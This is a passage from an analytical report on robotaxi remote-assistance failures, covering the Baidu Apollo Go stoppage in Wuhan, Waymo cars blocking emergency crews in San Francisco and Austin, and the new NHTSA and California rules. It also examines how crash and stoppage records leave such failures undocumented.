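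According to FintecDaily, an industry insider told The Paper that an unexpected event had probably triggered a safety self-check in the cars. This may well be true, but it describes how the cars reacted without explaining the event.

By the summer, Chinese articles presented the cause as settled. 凤凰网's July 9 article says the cars lost communication with the cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were. Its August article gives a cloud system failure as the cause. Neither article cites a source for its explanation. FintecDaily also describes a large cloud failure, but the same sentence notes that Apollo Go has not disclosed what triggered it.

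By the end of November, neither the government nor Baidu appeared to have published any findings. An official at Wuhan's transport bureau had said on April 2 that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation and of the company's corrective work. Bloomberg reported on July 24 that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, and FintecDaily wrote in September that Apollo Go had still not published the cause or its fixes.

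A failure in Baidu's cloud services, or in the cars' connection to them, is the best explanation on this evidence because it accounts for both the simultaneous stops and the dropped calls. This is still an inference, and it would explain why the cars ended their trips but not why so many stopped in the middle of a fast road. Zhu told Wang that the cars should ideally have been able to pull over. If they could not, or if their software did not use that ability, Apollo Go had a design problem that any long loss of contact could have exposed.

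### China's permit suspension

Apollo Go's customer service told Wang that operations in Wuhan had resumed, but on April 1 it confirmed that the company had stopped taking orders throughout the city. On April 14, divisions of the national industry, public security and transport ministries held a video meeting with provincial and city officials. They told local authorities to carry out self-inspections in light of recent safety events and to improve their emergency response, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Urges Orderly Road Testing of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2026). The trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2026) adds that the ministries plan national, local and company-level assessments of whether the technology is mature and safe enough.

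China suspended new permits for autonomous vehicles after the Baidu outage, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report of April 29, published in The Star as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The suspension reportedly barred companies with Level 4 cars from adding robotaxis to their fleets, starting new test projects or expanding to new cities. The sources did not know how long it would last. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

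The suspension did not stop existing services. Apollo Go's competitors Pony AI and WeRide said their Chinese services were running normally. Bloomberg also described an earlier freeze of several months, which began in late 2024 after Wuhan residents protested that Apollo Go would put taxi drivers out of work.

In July, Bloomberg's sources said that the industry-wide review had ended in late June and that some cities were gradually issuing permits again. One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. In October, the automaker Xpeng announced that it had a license to carry paying passengers in its robotaxis in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026). The government does not seem to have announced the start or end of the freeze, but Xpeng's publicly announced license is consistent with the reported resumption.

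Apollo Go's service returned unevenly. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) reports that the company had also paused service in other cities, and that by late June it was running again in Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen but not in Nanjing or Hefei. In Wuhan, residents began to see its cars in early July, some with safety drivers. In August, riders reported being able to order a car in three outlying districts, although in one of them orders went unaccepted for a long time.

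The status of the Wuhan service is now unclear. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), published on a Chinese business site on November 27, reports that local officials told a resident Apollo Go was running road tests in the city's economic development zone to prepare for a phased return of its commercial pilot. The August rides may have been part of such tests, or the company may have cut back its service again.

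王 describes new blue-green paint, and cards inside the cars that show where to find the emergency door pull and the escape hammer. The cards would help someone leave a stopped car, but none of the changes riders have noticed involve the connection or would prevent a stop.

A new national standard could matter more. A draft completed on June 16 allows remote assistance but says that the ADS should not rely on it to do the driving, according to 王. The draft also requires the car to reach a safe state with its own systems if communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The ministry released the mandatory standard in August, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026), a summary in People's Daily Online, does not mention remote assistance, so it does not show whether the final standard kept these provisions. If the standard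 accepts a stop in a travel lane as a safe state, cars that behaved as they did in Wuhan might comply.

### Backup links, pulling over and staggered restarts

An autonomous driving analyst told Wang that companies should reconsider the redundancy of their on-board systems, back-end platforms and communication links. Communication links are the easiest of these to duplicate, and a car can carry modems for two cellular networks. Suppose each network is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If the failures are independent, the car has no connection for only about 53 minutes a year. If the networks share a tenth of their downtime, which a power cut or heavy local demand could cause, the car has no connection for about nine hours a year.

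A second network might have helped Cruise in North Beach, unless the festival crowd had overloaded it too. It would not have helped in June 2022, when the cars lost contact with a server. That kind of failure calls for backup servers separate enough from the main ones that a single bad update or failed database can't take down both. An emergency voice line that bypasses the company's main servers would also help, because riders need it most when other systems have failed.

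Better onboard behavior covers more cases because it doesn't depend on why the car lost contact. The car just has to keep driving until it finds a reasonable place to stop. On an elevated road without a shoulder, that could mean continuing to the next exit. At 60 km/h, the car would travel three kilometers in three minutes. It could encounter a situation on the way that it can't handle without remote guidance, but three minutes without supervision seems much safer than two hours at a standstill among trucks.

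This works only if the driving software and sensors are working properly. A car with a failing sensor may have to stop quickly, even in a bad place. The software should therefore treat a lost connection and a driving fault differently. It is not publicly known whether Apollo Go's software did so in March.

Staggered restarts help keep cars from overloading a server as it recovers. Without them, every car may try to reconnect at once. If 500 cars each try every ten seconds, the server receives 3,000 attempts a minute. If it can handle only 600, most attempts fail, the cars try again, and the overload may continue or crash the server again. If each car instead waits for a random time of up to five minutes, the server receives about 100 attempts a minute, and the whole fleet reconnects within about five minutes. The company could let cars on fast roads reconnect first.

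Staggering also helps with software updates. A company that sends an update to ten cars and waits a day before sending it to the rest will strand at most ten cars if the update is faulty. None of this helps a rider during the first minutes of an outage, so making sure the cars can pull over should come first.

A car's response to a lost connection is also the easiest to test. With a safety driver on board, a company can cut the connection on elevated roads, in tunnels and on narrow streets, and record where the car stops. Apollo Go is already running road tests in Wuhan, and residents would learn more from the results of such a trial than from a change in the cars' appearance.

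## Emergency crews who could not get a car moved

When a stopped robotaxi blocks a fire engine on its way to an emergency, the crew can't see why the car has stopped and doesn't work for the company that runs it. Most public information about such cases comes from San Francisco and Austin, and nearly all of it concerns Waymo.

### From hand signals to a tow truck

A San Francisco fire crew starts with hand signals, according to SFMTA. If the car doesn't respond, a firefighter talks to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. The company's representative may then try to move the car remotely. If that fails, the company can release the car so that a firefighter can drive it out of the way. Crews and 911 dispatchers can also call the first responder hotline, and the company can send its own people to retrieve the car.

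Emergency crews can lose several minutes trying hand signals before anyone calls for help. In April 2026, police lieutenant William White told Austin's council that officers had noticed since July 2023 that driverless cars struggled to follow people directing traffic. White said the cars obey traffic lights more reliably than they obey an officer at the intersection, The Austin Chronicle reported.

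The next delay is waiting for someone to answer. That person must then work out which car the caller means, which may be hard if several Waymos are in a row.

Reaching a person doesn't guarantee that the car moves. On an ordinary street, Waymo's remote staff can only propose a move, which the automated driving system might not carry out. KQED reported that Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department, told city supervisors that crews can't always get through by phone and that remote staff sometimes can't move the car. Someone then has to drive it. A firefighter on the scene can do this within a minute or two once the company releases the car, while a field crew first has to get through the same traffic.

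Some cars get stuck in ways that remote help cannot fix. In October 2025, a Waymo entered a fire scene in Austin and backed over a hose. Once the hose filled with pressurized water, the car was stuck.

### Thirty-one calls to the hotline

During the San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025, requests from Waymo's cars overwhelmed the company's remote assistants. The city's 911 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, or about five minutes each. SFMTA says dispatchers spent a large majority of this time on hold, though it can't document that in detail.

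One call accounted for 53 of those 156 minutes, and the other 30 calls averaged about three and a half minutes. A short call could mean either that Waymo answered quickly or that the dispatcher gave up.

The dispatchers received 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with 2,785 on an average day. Most of the calls were unrelated to driverless cars, but a dispatcher on hold with Waymo has less attention for other callers and for the crews who depend on dispatchers for radio support.

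Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests from its cars, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation planning agency. This is plausible because Waymo counts the team that deals with police and fire crews among its remote assistants. That team may also have been answering requests from cars at dark traffic lights, which would have left fewer people for the hotline, but Waymo has not said whether this happened. A hotline is most useful when many cars are stuck, so it needs some staff who only answer its calls.

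Waymo had also been slow to respond before the December blackout. On June 8, 2025, the city sent several messages over about four hours asking companies to keep their cars out of an area. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times without getting an effective response. The calls totaled 38 minutes, and the average of 7.6 minutes per call was longer than in December. Waymo addressed the problem only after the mayor sent a text message, which SFMTA says had never been necessary before.

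SFMTA mentions the June calls only in a footnote and does not identify the emergency or give the number of cars in the way. Still, Waymo had more than six months' warning that dispatchers could fail to get help through the hotline. In December, the mayor again had to contact the company directly.

### An ambulance and two fires

Fire department records identify three emergencies on December 20 in which Waymos got in the way.

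At 2:18 p.m., the department sent firefighters to the substation where the outage had begun. They arrived two minutes later, found a Waymo blocking traffic and moved it themselves to make room for the units behind them. This was well before the surge in requests at about 5 p.m., so the backlog probably wasn't the cause. SFMTA doesn't say how long it took to move the car or whether the firefighters contacted Waymo first.

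The longest recorded delay affected an ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. for an address near Natoma and 7th Streets. A disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 and asked Waymo to move the car. At 5:55 they called again to ask when Waymo's field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late.

The two calls were 27 minutes apart. By the second, the city was asking about a field team, so somebody at Waymo had probably taken the request already. If so, much of the delay came after Waymo had answered. The record doesn't show why the ambulance couldn't take another route, why nobody on the scene drove the car away, or what condition the patient was in.

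The third case was a fire near Grant Avenue. The department sent crews at 5:32 p.m., and the first unit arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo fully blocking Grant Avenue at Sacramento Street delayed another. At 5:32 and 5:37, the city had sent messages telling driverless car companies to avoid the area. A dispatcher called the hotline about the blocked street at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53. SFMTA doesn't say when Waymo answered or how late the delayed unit was.

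It is also unclear whether the car on Grant Avenue stopped before or after the 5:32 message to stay away. Acting on the message might have prevented the blockage, but only if the car arrived afterward.

### What Waymo conceded in March

At the supervisors' hearing on March 2, 2026, Waymo's Sam Cooper took full responsibility for "the communication gaps" of that evening. Cooper also said "we did not perform well", as quoted in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

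Cooper said Waymo had since made sure a line of communication would always be open during large-scale events. The company also planned to update its training for first responders. SFCTA also lists extra training for the people who answer the hotline and a triage system that ranks problems by urgency. Triage could have helped on Grant Avenue, because a fire crew's call would go ahead of a car waiting at a quiet intersection. Triage helps less when a car needs a field team, unless the team is close by.

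Waymo would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into its software, a change that the fire and emergency management departments both wanted. Cooper offered to discuss it after the hearing. The company also declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the emergency management department, and other city leaders complained that first responders had become "default roadside assistance". Waymo's representatives agreed that the company relied on them too much. The complaint is fair because crews have to move cars too often and wait too long for permission. It still makes sense for crews to move cars, since a firefighter already beside the car can usually clear the road sooner than a Waymo employee who has to drive there.

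*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation in which San Francisco officials said police were frequently called to help with stalled robotaxis. Waymo's staff also ask for welfare checks on passengers who don't get out, some of whom turn out to be drunk and asleep. Waymo told CNN it had cut its own emergency calls about passengers by more than 50%. That should free up some police time, but it doesn't address cars that block a street.

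### The blocked ambulance in Austin

The day before the hearing, a gunman killed three people outside a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin. The first 911 call came at 1:58 a.m. About eight minutes later, a Waymo on its way to pick up a rider stopped in the middle of Nueces Street, in front of an ambulance. Waymo said the car had found the road blocked and begun a U-turn, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*. A bystander filmed the car stopped sideways across the street.

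A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a code on the side of the car to contact Waymo, as the company's guide for first responders instructs. Axios reports that the officer got in about 30 seconds later, then took nearly a minute to disengage the automated driving system and drive off. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. Austin police said moving the car took "a few minutes", according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026). The Texas Tribune (2026), using the video, reported that the car was moved within two minutes of the officer's arrival. Meanwhile, the ambulance had left to find another route.

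The public evidence shows Waymo's remote staff becoming involved at the end, when they talked with the officer and helped release the car. No published account shows that the car had asked for guidance before the officer arrived, or that a remote assistant had approved the U-turn. Axios wrote that the car "got stuck thinking" as it tried to do two things at once, but did not attribute this explanation to Waymo. A late or wrong answer from a remote assistant could also have held the car there, but there is no public evidence of one.

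*Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* (Natario, 2026) reports that the officer could be heard telling the operator that the car had to move because of an active shooter. The operator may not yet have connected the car with the shooting, or the officer may have been repeating this to hurry things along.

A less publicized blockage nearby lasted longer. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, but four or five Waymos were lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe Streets with ambulances waiting behind them. Firefighters and police tried for several minutes to wave the cars south while the traffic light cycled several times. The cars moved after the responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance, according to the Chronicle.

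Remote help probably got those cars moving, though the account doesn't describe what the staff did. If so, most of the recorded delay came before the call, while the responders were relying on hand signals. A crew that expects hand signals to fail could call immediately, but it would be better if the cars recognized the signals.

Both blockages might have been avoidable. Austin expects companies to keep their cars about 1,000 feet from a major emergency. Council member Paige Ellis said the restricted area was in place about half an hour after the dispatchers' instruction to stay clear. Waymo said it placed its first avoidance zones as soon as it learned of the incident from the city, and enlarged them as the scale became clearer. Roger Patterson, a commander with the county's emergency medical service, said the zone was much smaller than the expected radius.

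These accounts are compatible if Waymo set up a small zone quickly and took half an hour to expand it to full size. A zone with half the expected radius covers a quarter of the expected area. But nobody has published when the city gave its instruction or where the zones' boundaries were, so it's unclear which cars a prompt, full-size zone would have kept out.

The emergency medical service said the blockage on Nueces Street had no significant impact on patient care, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). Other responders had reached the scene within 57 seconds. The service's statement, made on the day of the shooting, concerned one ambulance. The Chronicle reports no separate assessment of the delay at Guadalupe Street, where more than one ambulance was waiting.

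Waymo declined to attend a public council meeting about the shooting on April 29. It said it had already briefed more than 15 city officials and given them a confidential account that included planned improvements to its emergency procedures. Council member Zo Qadri said the city had no verbal or written commitment to the fixes its staff had proposed, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo declines to meet with Austin leaders*. Texas law leaves the regulation of driverless cars to the state, so the city couldn't require those fixes.

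### NHTSA's demand in July

In a July 8, 2026 letter to developers of driverless cars, the federal regulator NHTSA (2026) described a clear pattern of interference with first responders over the preceding months. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases.

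Leong (2026) reports in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* that first responder leaders told regulators that driverless fleets, Waymo's in particular, seemed to be "backsliding". NHTSA published no counts with its letter, so outsiders can't check whether interference became more common per mile or only grew with the fleets.

Morrison told companies to focus their resources on the problem immediately, and said NHTSA would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. This was softer than the headline of The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, which gives the end of July as the deadline for a fix. Morrison named no penalty, though he wrote that the agency would keep using its enforcement powers against companies that left significant safety concerns unaddressed.

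No company appears to have published a reply, and neither NHTSA nor the companies appear to have reported what came of the meetings. The closest thing to a public answer came a month before the letter, when Waymo told CNN that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides and that it was working on the issues cities and regulators had raised. Most rides never come near an emergency, so a more useful measure would be how often a Waymo gets in the way when it meets an ambulance or a fire scene.

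Morrison's letter concerns what the cars detect and how they respond, and doesn't mention hotlines or remote staff. A company could satisfy it with better software while dispatchers still waited on hold. Better software would make many of those calls unnecessary, but dispatchers will still need to call when a car breaks down in front of a fire station.

### California's 30 seconds and two minutes

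California's rules address how long emergency crews wait to reach a person. The legislature passed the underlying law, AB 1777, in 2024, after complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. The DMV adopted the rules on April 28, 2026, and the emergency response provisions took effect on July 1.

Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a robotaxi company must certify that:

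- it staffs an emergency line whenever its cars are on public roads, and picks up calls within 30 seconds
- an official standing near a car can reach remote staff through its voice device, also within 30 seconds
- remote staff can immobilize the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs
- the company directs its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an emergency official's message

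The people who answer must have "situational awareness" of the car, so a call center that merely takes a message shouldn't qualify.

California also sets standards for remote staff. Remote assistants need training and a valid driver's license, and must be able to immobilize a car and follow first responders' instructions. The DMV accepts foreign licenses, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), so Waymo can keep using its centers in the Philippines. Remote drivers must have held a license for three years and have no negligent-driving points. An earlier draft of the rules required a permit for both jobs, but the final version requires one only for remote drivers, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The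 section that applies these standards to commercial robotaxis gives no later start date, so the standards have probably applied since April.

The 30-second limit would have made the largest difference to the hotline calls. If Waymo had met it on December 20, callers would have waited at most 15.5 minutes in total for answers to the 31 calls. The dispatcher who called about Grant Avenue would have reached someone by 5:44 p.m. instead of still being on hold at 5:53. The limit would also have covered the five calls of June 8, though an answer within 30 seconds might not have given the city the effective response it was missing.

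Even if Waymo had answered the 5:28 call immediately, the ambulance near Natoma Street would still have been waiting for a field team. The duty to let officials move the car could have helped more. If the car was drivable and someone on the scene had taken it over as quickly as the officer did in Austin, the road might have been clear a few minutes after the call. But the rule sets no time limit for moving or releasing a car. It also joins the three abilities with "or", so it is unclear whether a company needs all of them.

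The two-minute rule might have helped on Grant Avenue, where Waymo would have had to direct its cars away by 5:34, two minutes before the first fire crew arrived. This would have worked only if the blocking car had not yet entered the area or could still leave. Neither time limit would have prevented the blockage at the substation, because the Waymo was already there when the firefighters arrived.

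California's rule does not apply in Austin. If it had, it would have cut the half hour that Ellis described to two minutes, at least for issuing the instruction. It would have made little difference to the officer on Nueces Street, who reached Waymo quickly anyway.

The two-minute limit covers only issuing an instruction. A car that has stopped because it can't find a way forward will receive the instruction but stay where it is. According to its statement of reasons, the California DMV settled on the limit's wording after commenters objected that its draft went beyond the law. In its April announcement, the DMV described the requirement more strongly, saying that cars inside a restricted zone must leave and that it could restrict or suspend a company's permit for violations.

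California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lets officials send the message by any commonly available method and identify the place by address, intersection or coordinates, so dispatchers don't have to learn a different system for each company. But if an employee has to read the message and draw the zone by hand, a surge could delay that work too. The direct software link that San Francisco requested would remove this manual step.

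The DMV can now also cut a company's fleet or hours without suspending its whole permit, which makes a penalty for slow responses more credible. Police can issue notices when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the notices carry no set penalty, according to the Assembly's background paper.

There are no public figures on how quickly companies have answered emergency calls since the rules took effect on July 1. Three days later, during the July 4 gridlock, the manual overrides meant for public safety staff reportedly failed to work as designed. If a car has an override, the rules require that it let police and firefighters immobilize or move the car as an emergency demands, so such a failure matters even if Waymo answered every call on time. Companies must now report how many minutes an immobilized car stood before a person drove it and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle,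 which would show whether faster answers are clearing the road.

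## What the official records show and leave out

California's new figures on immobilized cars will join several older kinds of official record, most of which regulators designed to document crashes or vehicle defects. The older records include a remote assistant's late or wrong answer only if it leads to a crash or a recall, and they sometimes omit it even then.

### Crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to write and submit their own reports of certain crashes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, defines a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. A company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to a hospital, an air bag deployed, a vehicle needed a tow, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian,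 cyclist or similar road user. Companies report most lesser crashes monthly. Failing to report fully or truthfully can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

Companies must report even trivial damage if the robotaxi was the only vehicle in the crash or if it hit something. Tesla therefore had to report that a robotaxi under a remote driver's control had touched a parked SUV at 0.4 mph. Companies generally don't have to report light damage if another driver ran into the robotaxi, so they may have nothing to report when somebody bumps a car from behind while it waits in a traffic lane for a remote assistant. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA acknowledged that automated technology can contribute to an incident while the car is stopped, but pointed out that companies still have to report the more severe cases.

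The order covers a crash only if the ADS was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. If a company counts its ADS as disengaged once a remote driver takes over, a crash more than 30 seconds after the handover would fall outside the order. A car moving at 10 mph travels 440 feet in that time. Tesla marked the ADS as engaged in all five of its crashes with a remote person driving. Either it treats the system as engaged throughout a remote drive, or all five crashes happened soon after the handover. If they all happened soon after the handover, there could be other crashes later in remote drives that Tesla never had to report, though nothing public suggests that there are.

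In a Waymo crash report from May 2026, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), the field for the type of driver or operator is filled in as "None". Waymo's remote assistants advise but do not drive, so the entry would presumably be the same for a crash that followed a wrong answer from an assistant. Readers would learn about that answer only if Waymo mentioned it in the narrative, where the company describes what happened in its own words.

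The narrative is also one of only three items that a company may ask NHTSA to keep confidential, along with the software version and whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for. NHTSA can refuse such a request.

### Tesla's redactions and the entry "Remote"

Tesla used this exception for every narrative it filed until May 2026. According to Electrek, no other company reporting automated driving crashes did so, and Waymo, Zoox and the smaller developers Avride and May Mobility filed detailed accounts. Tesla argued that it would "suffer financial harm" if the data became public.

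The 17 narratives that came out in May largely helped Tesla's case on fault, because in most of the crashes another driver had hit its car. But they also showed for the first time that remote drivers were controlling the cars that hit the fence and the construction barricade in Austin. While the narratives were blacked out, those two crashes looked like ordinary collisions with fixed objects, and a reader would naturally have blamed the software.

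Tesla first entered "Remote (Commercial / Test)" in the operator field for the Houston crash of May 2026. In its 21 other reports up to then, it had left the field blank or listed someone inside the car. A search of that field would therefore have found only one of the three crashes then known to involve a remote driver. In both earlier crashes the car had an employee on board, so listing an operator in the vehicle might have been defensible, but it would not have shown who was steering.

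The fields can also contradict the narrative. In a June report from Austin, Tesla wrote that its car had stopped behind an SUV, which then reversed into it, but entered "Backing" in the field for the car's movement before the crash. Anyone counting remote-driving crashes has to read both parts of each report, and until May 2026 outsiders could see only the fields in Tesla's.

### Blocked streets and passed buses

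The Austin school bus case did not require a crash report because it involved no impact. Nor did the 40-minute ambulance delay during the San Francisco blackout, or any of that day's 1,593 stoppages that occurred without a collision. These events became public through bus cameras, dispatch logs, bystanders' videos and questions from a judge. A similar failure that nobody saw may have left no public trace.

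NHTSA considered changes to the order this spring and decided against them. It had received 14 comments on a proposal to extend its approval to collect the reports, most of which supported the proposal but suggested changes. NHTSA replied that requiring companies to report near misses would add to their reporting burden, which it already estimates at 19,208 hours a year. It regards the order as an early warning of defects, and it also uses complaints and news reports to decide what to investigate.

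The agency's concern about near misses in general is reasonable, because companies would have to judge what counts as one, and thousands of vague reports could make the useful ones hard to find. NHTSA could avoid much of this with a narrower rule that required a report whenever a car received a traffic citation within, say, a minute of acting on a remote assistant's answer. The company would only have to compare its citations with its remote session logs. This rule would have covered the pass on East Oltorf Street if police had issued a citation, but it would not cover a blocked ambulance, which would need a separate rule.

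NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which may give the public another chance to propose such changes. The current version runs for three years from April 2025.

California has gone further by requiring companies, since July 1, 2026, to respond within 72 hours to a police notice of an alleged traffic violation, according to Inside Global Tech. The DMV can also send a Preliminary Information Notice, which requires the company to submit information about traffic violations or risky behavior. If a robotaxi illegally passed a bus in San Francisco, there could now be an official record of it even if nobody was hurt. Whether the record mentioned a remote assistant would depend on what the DMV asked and what the company volunteered.

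The California DMV has begun to require data on system failures and hard braking as well as immobilizations. A hard-braking record could help show where a car's software had to correct for bad remote advice, but only if the company linked the record to the remote session.

### Recall reports and answers to NHTSA

A company files a recall report after deciding that its vehicles or equipment have a safety defect. The report describes the defect, the steps that led to the recall and the remedy. It mentions remote staff only if the company considers them relevant to one of these. Waymo's December 2025 school bus recall report, published by NHTSA, does not mention them. The form has a separate space for the cause, but Waymo left it empty and explained what went wrong in the software under the description of the defect.

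One remote assistant's mistake would not usually lead to a recall, because the company can retrain or replace the person without changing any car. A prompt that encourages wrong answers, or software that acts on an answer that conflicts with the car's camera data, is closer to a defect. If the NTSB finds either problem in the Austin case, NHTSA could reasonably ask why Waymo has not issued a recall.

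NHTSA can learn more by questioning the company directly. In one set of questions to Waymo about school zones and the detection of children, it asked when each car had requested remote help, where the remote staff were, and how much delay the connection had. It also asked for the full extent of the remote staff's exchange with any employee on board. These details would help distinguish a slow response by remote staff from a slow response by the car. The public copy of Waymo's reply shows the questions, but the answers appear to be redacted.

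A company can have good reasons to withhold some of this material, such as details of how its software detects children. The time of a car's request for help is harder to defend as a trade secret. NHTSA presumably has the withheld information, so the redactions limit public scrutiny more than they limit the agency's investigation.

NTSB investigators can obtain a company's records and publish the parts that explain what happened. Their preliminary report on the Austin case gave the question the car sent, the assistant's answer and the city where the assistant worked. Without that report, the January 12 pass would probably look like another case of the software defect behind Waymo's recall a month earlier. The board investigates very few incidents, though, so most robotaxi problems will never be documented this way.

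### Who may see the stoppage data

Companies report stoppage events to the California Public Utilities Commission every quarter. Waymo claims confidentiality for its quarterly figures, and at a conference before the commission's judge on January 9, 2026, it made the same claim for its figures from the blackout. Three weeks later it released the totals for the day of the blackout, but said it still claimed confidentiality for the quarterly reports and in every other context.

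San Francisco welcomed the totals but wants the number, duration and location of the stops. SFMTA said in its February filing that without these details the city cannot tell how long cars stood near fire stations, hospitals or transit lines. Waymo had said only that more than 96% of the stops ended without someone retrieving the car, so the city had to assume that as many as 64 ended with a retrieval. Waymo's own count turned out to be 62. The city has no similar way to estimate how long the stops lasted.

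SFMTA asked the commission to reject, as soon as possible, confidentiality claims for stops on public roads. It also wants the commission to decide in advance which types of data are public, so the city does not have to repeat the arguments that ride-hailing companies have prolonged for more than a decade.

Waymo has argued since September 2024, when the commission was still writing the definition, that a stoppage event does not prove the car needed help. For example, a robotaxi stuck behind a delivery van for three minutes might request guidance, and a remote assistant might suggest a way around just as the van drives off. The log would show a long stop, a reply and the car moving again, although the reply made no difference. Waymo says nobody can identify all such cases with certainty unless an expert reviews each stop.

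This is a good reason not to treat the total as a count of failures by remote staff, but it doesn't justify keeping the data secret. A stop's length and location can be measured whatever its cause, and a stopped car delays a fire engine just as long whether or not the car needed help. SFMTA proposed that city staff and the companies review the stops together, which would answer much of Waymo's objection. Waymo did not explain in its note on confidentiality what harm publication would do. Exact locations might show competitors where its cars are busiest, but the commission could address that by delaying publication or rounding locations to the nearest few blocks.

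Even the data San Francisco wants would not be enough to identify slow remote assistance without the time of each request and reply.

### What seven companies would not tell a senator

Senator Markey came closest to asking for this information across the industry. On February 3, 2026, he sent 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to say how often their remote staff step in, and a senator acting alone cannot compel an answer.

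The report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey gives no reasons for the companies' refusals, but the office suspects that their cars depend on people more than their advertising implies. Competition may also have played a part, and a count of requests alone would be easy to misread. Waymo's cars ask for confirmation even when they could confidently proceed. If one company's cars sent 100 requests per 1,000 miles but waited for only two answers, while another's sent ten and waited for all ten, the first company would look ten times as dependent on people even though its cars waited only a fifth as often. The companies could have avoided this confusion by reporting how often their cars waited and for how long.

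Markey's staff got fuller answers about transmission delay. Nuro reported 200 milliseconds one way. Motional reported 300 milliseconds from the car to the remote assistant and 80 in the other direction. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds, and Zoox's was 333. These delays matter for a remote driver, but they account for only a tiny part of the delays in the documented cases. The companies withheld the figures that would show how long a car waits for a person.

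The report also raises the possibility that the assistant in the Austin case lacked a US driver's license or was looking at an outdated picture. The assistant probably had a US license, since they worked in Michigan and only Waymo's overseas staff can do the job with just a local license. The picture may have been outdated, but a normal delay of 150 milliseconds would hardly matter when the bus and the car are both standing still.

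### Grading the evidence

Some of these records are much stronger evidence than others. The table's evidence column gives the best public basis for believing that remote help failed: an investigator found it, the company admitted it, the company described it in a crash report, or outsiders inferred it. Cruise's 2022 failures need a separate entry because they became known through internal documents.

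| Case | Failure of remote help | Best evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | Late answers to cars and a jammed hotline | Admitted by the company | Number of requests and length of waits |
| Waymo, Austin school bus, January 2026 | Wrong answer | Found by an investigator, in a preliminary account | Why the assistant answered "No" |
| Waymo, Chandler, May 2021, and San Francisco, January 2024 | Wrong guidance | Admitted by the company | What the remote staff saw |
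| Tesla, five crashes in Texas, July 2025 to August 2026 | Remote driver hit an object or a parked car | Described in the company's crash reports | Why the remote drivers made contact |
| Cruise, San Francisco, May and June 2022 | Cars lost contact with remote staff | Internal documents described by WIRED | How often it happened |
| Cruise, North Beach, August 2023 | Poor connection | Admitted by the company | Whether festival crowds overloaded the network |
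| Baidu Apollo Go, Wuhan, March 2026 | Cars probably lost contact with support systems | Inferred by outsiders | The official cause |

The grades show where the evidence comes from, which is only a rough guide to its strength. A company's admission is usually believable because it is embarrassing, but blaming a remote assistant can do a company less harm than blaming its software, since one person's mistake does not imply a defect in every car. For the red-light incident in San Francisco in January 2024, the only public evidence that the error was human is Waymo's statement. The Austin finding is better supported because the NTSB published the question and the answer, though it probably got both from Waymo's records.

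Tesla's reports establish that a remote person was driving at the moment of impact, but not who or what was at fault.

The Wuhan case has the weakest evidence and the largest number of stranded cars. An official finding could move it to the top grade, or remove it from the table if the cause had nothing to do with communications.

### A remote assistant after a crash in Santa Monica

Remote staff also appear in records of incidents they did not cause. On January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child had got out of a car in a line of traffic and quickly crossed the street in front of it. The Waymo was traveling at 17 mph and braked but hit the child, who fell and then walked to the curb with minor injuries.

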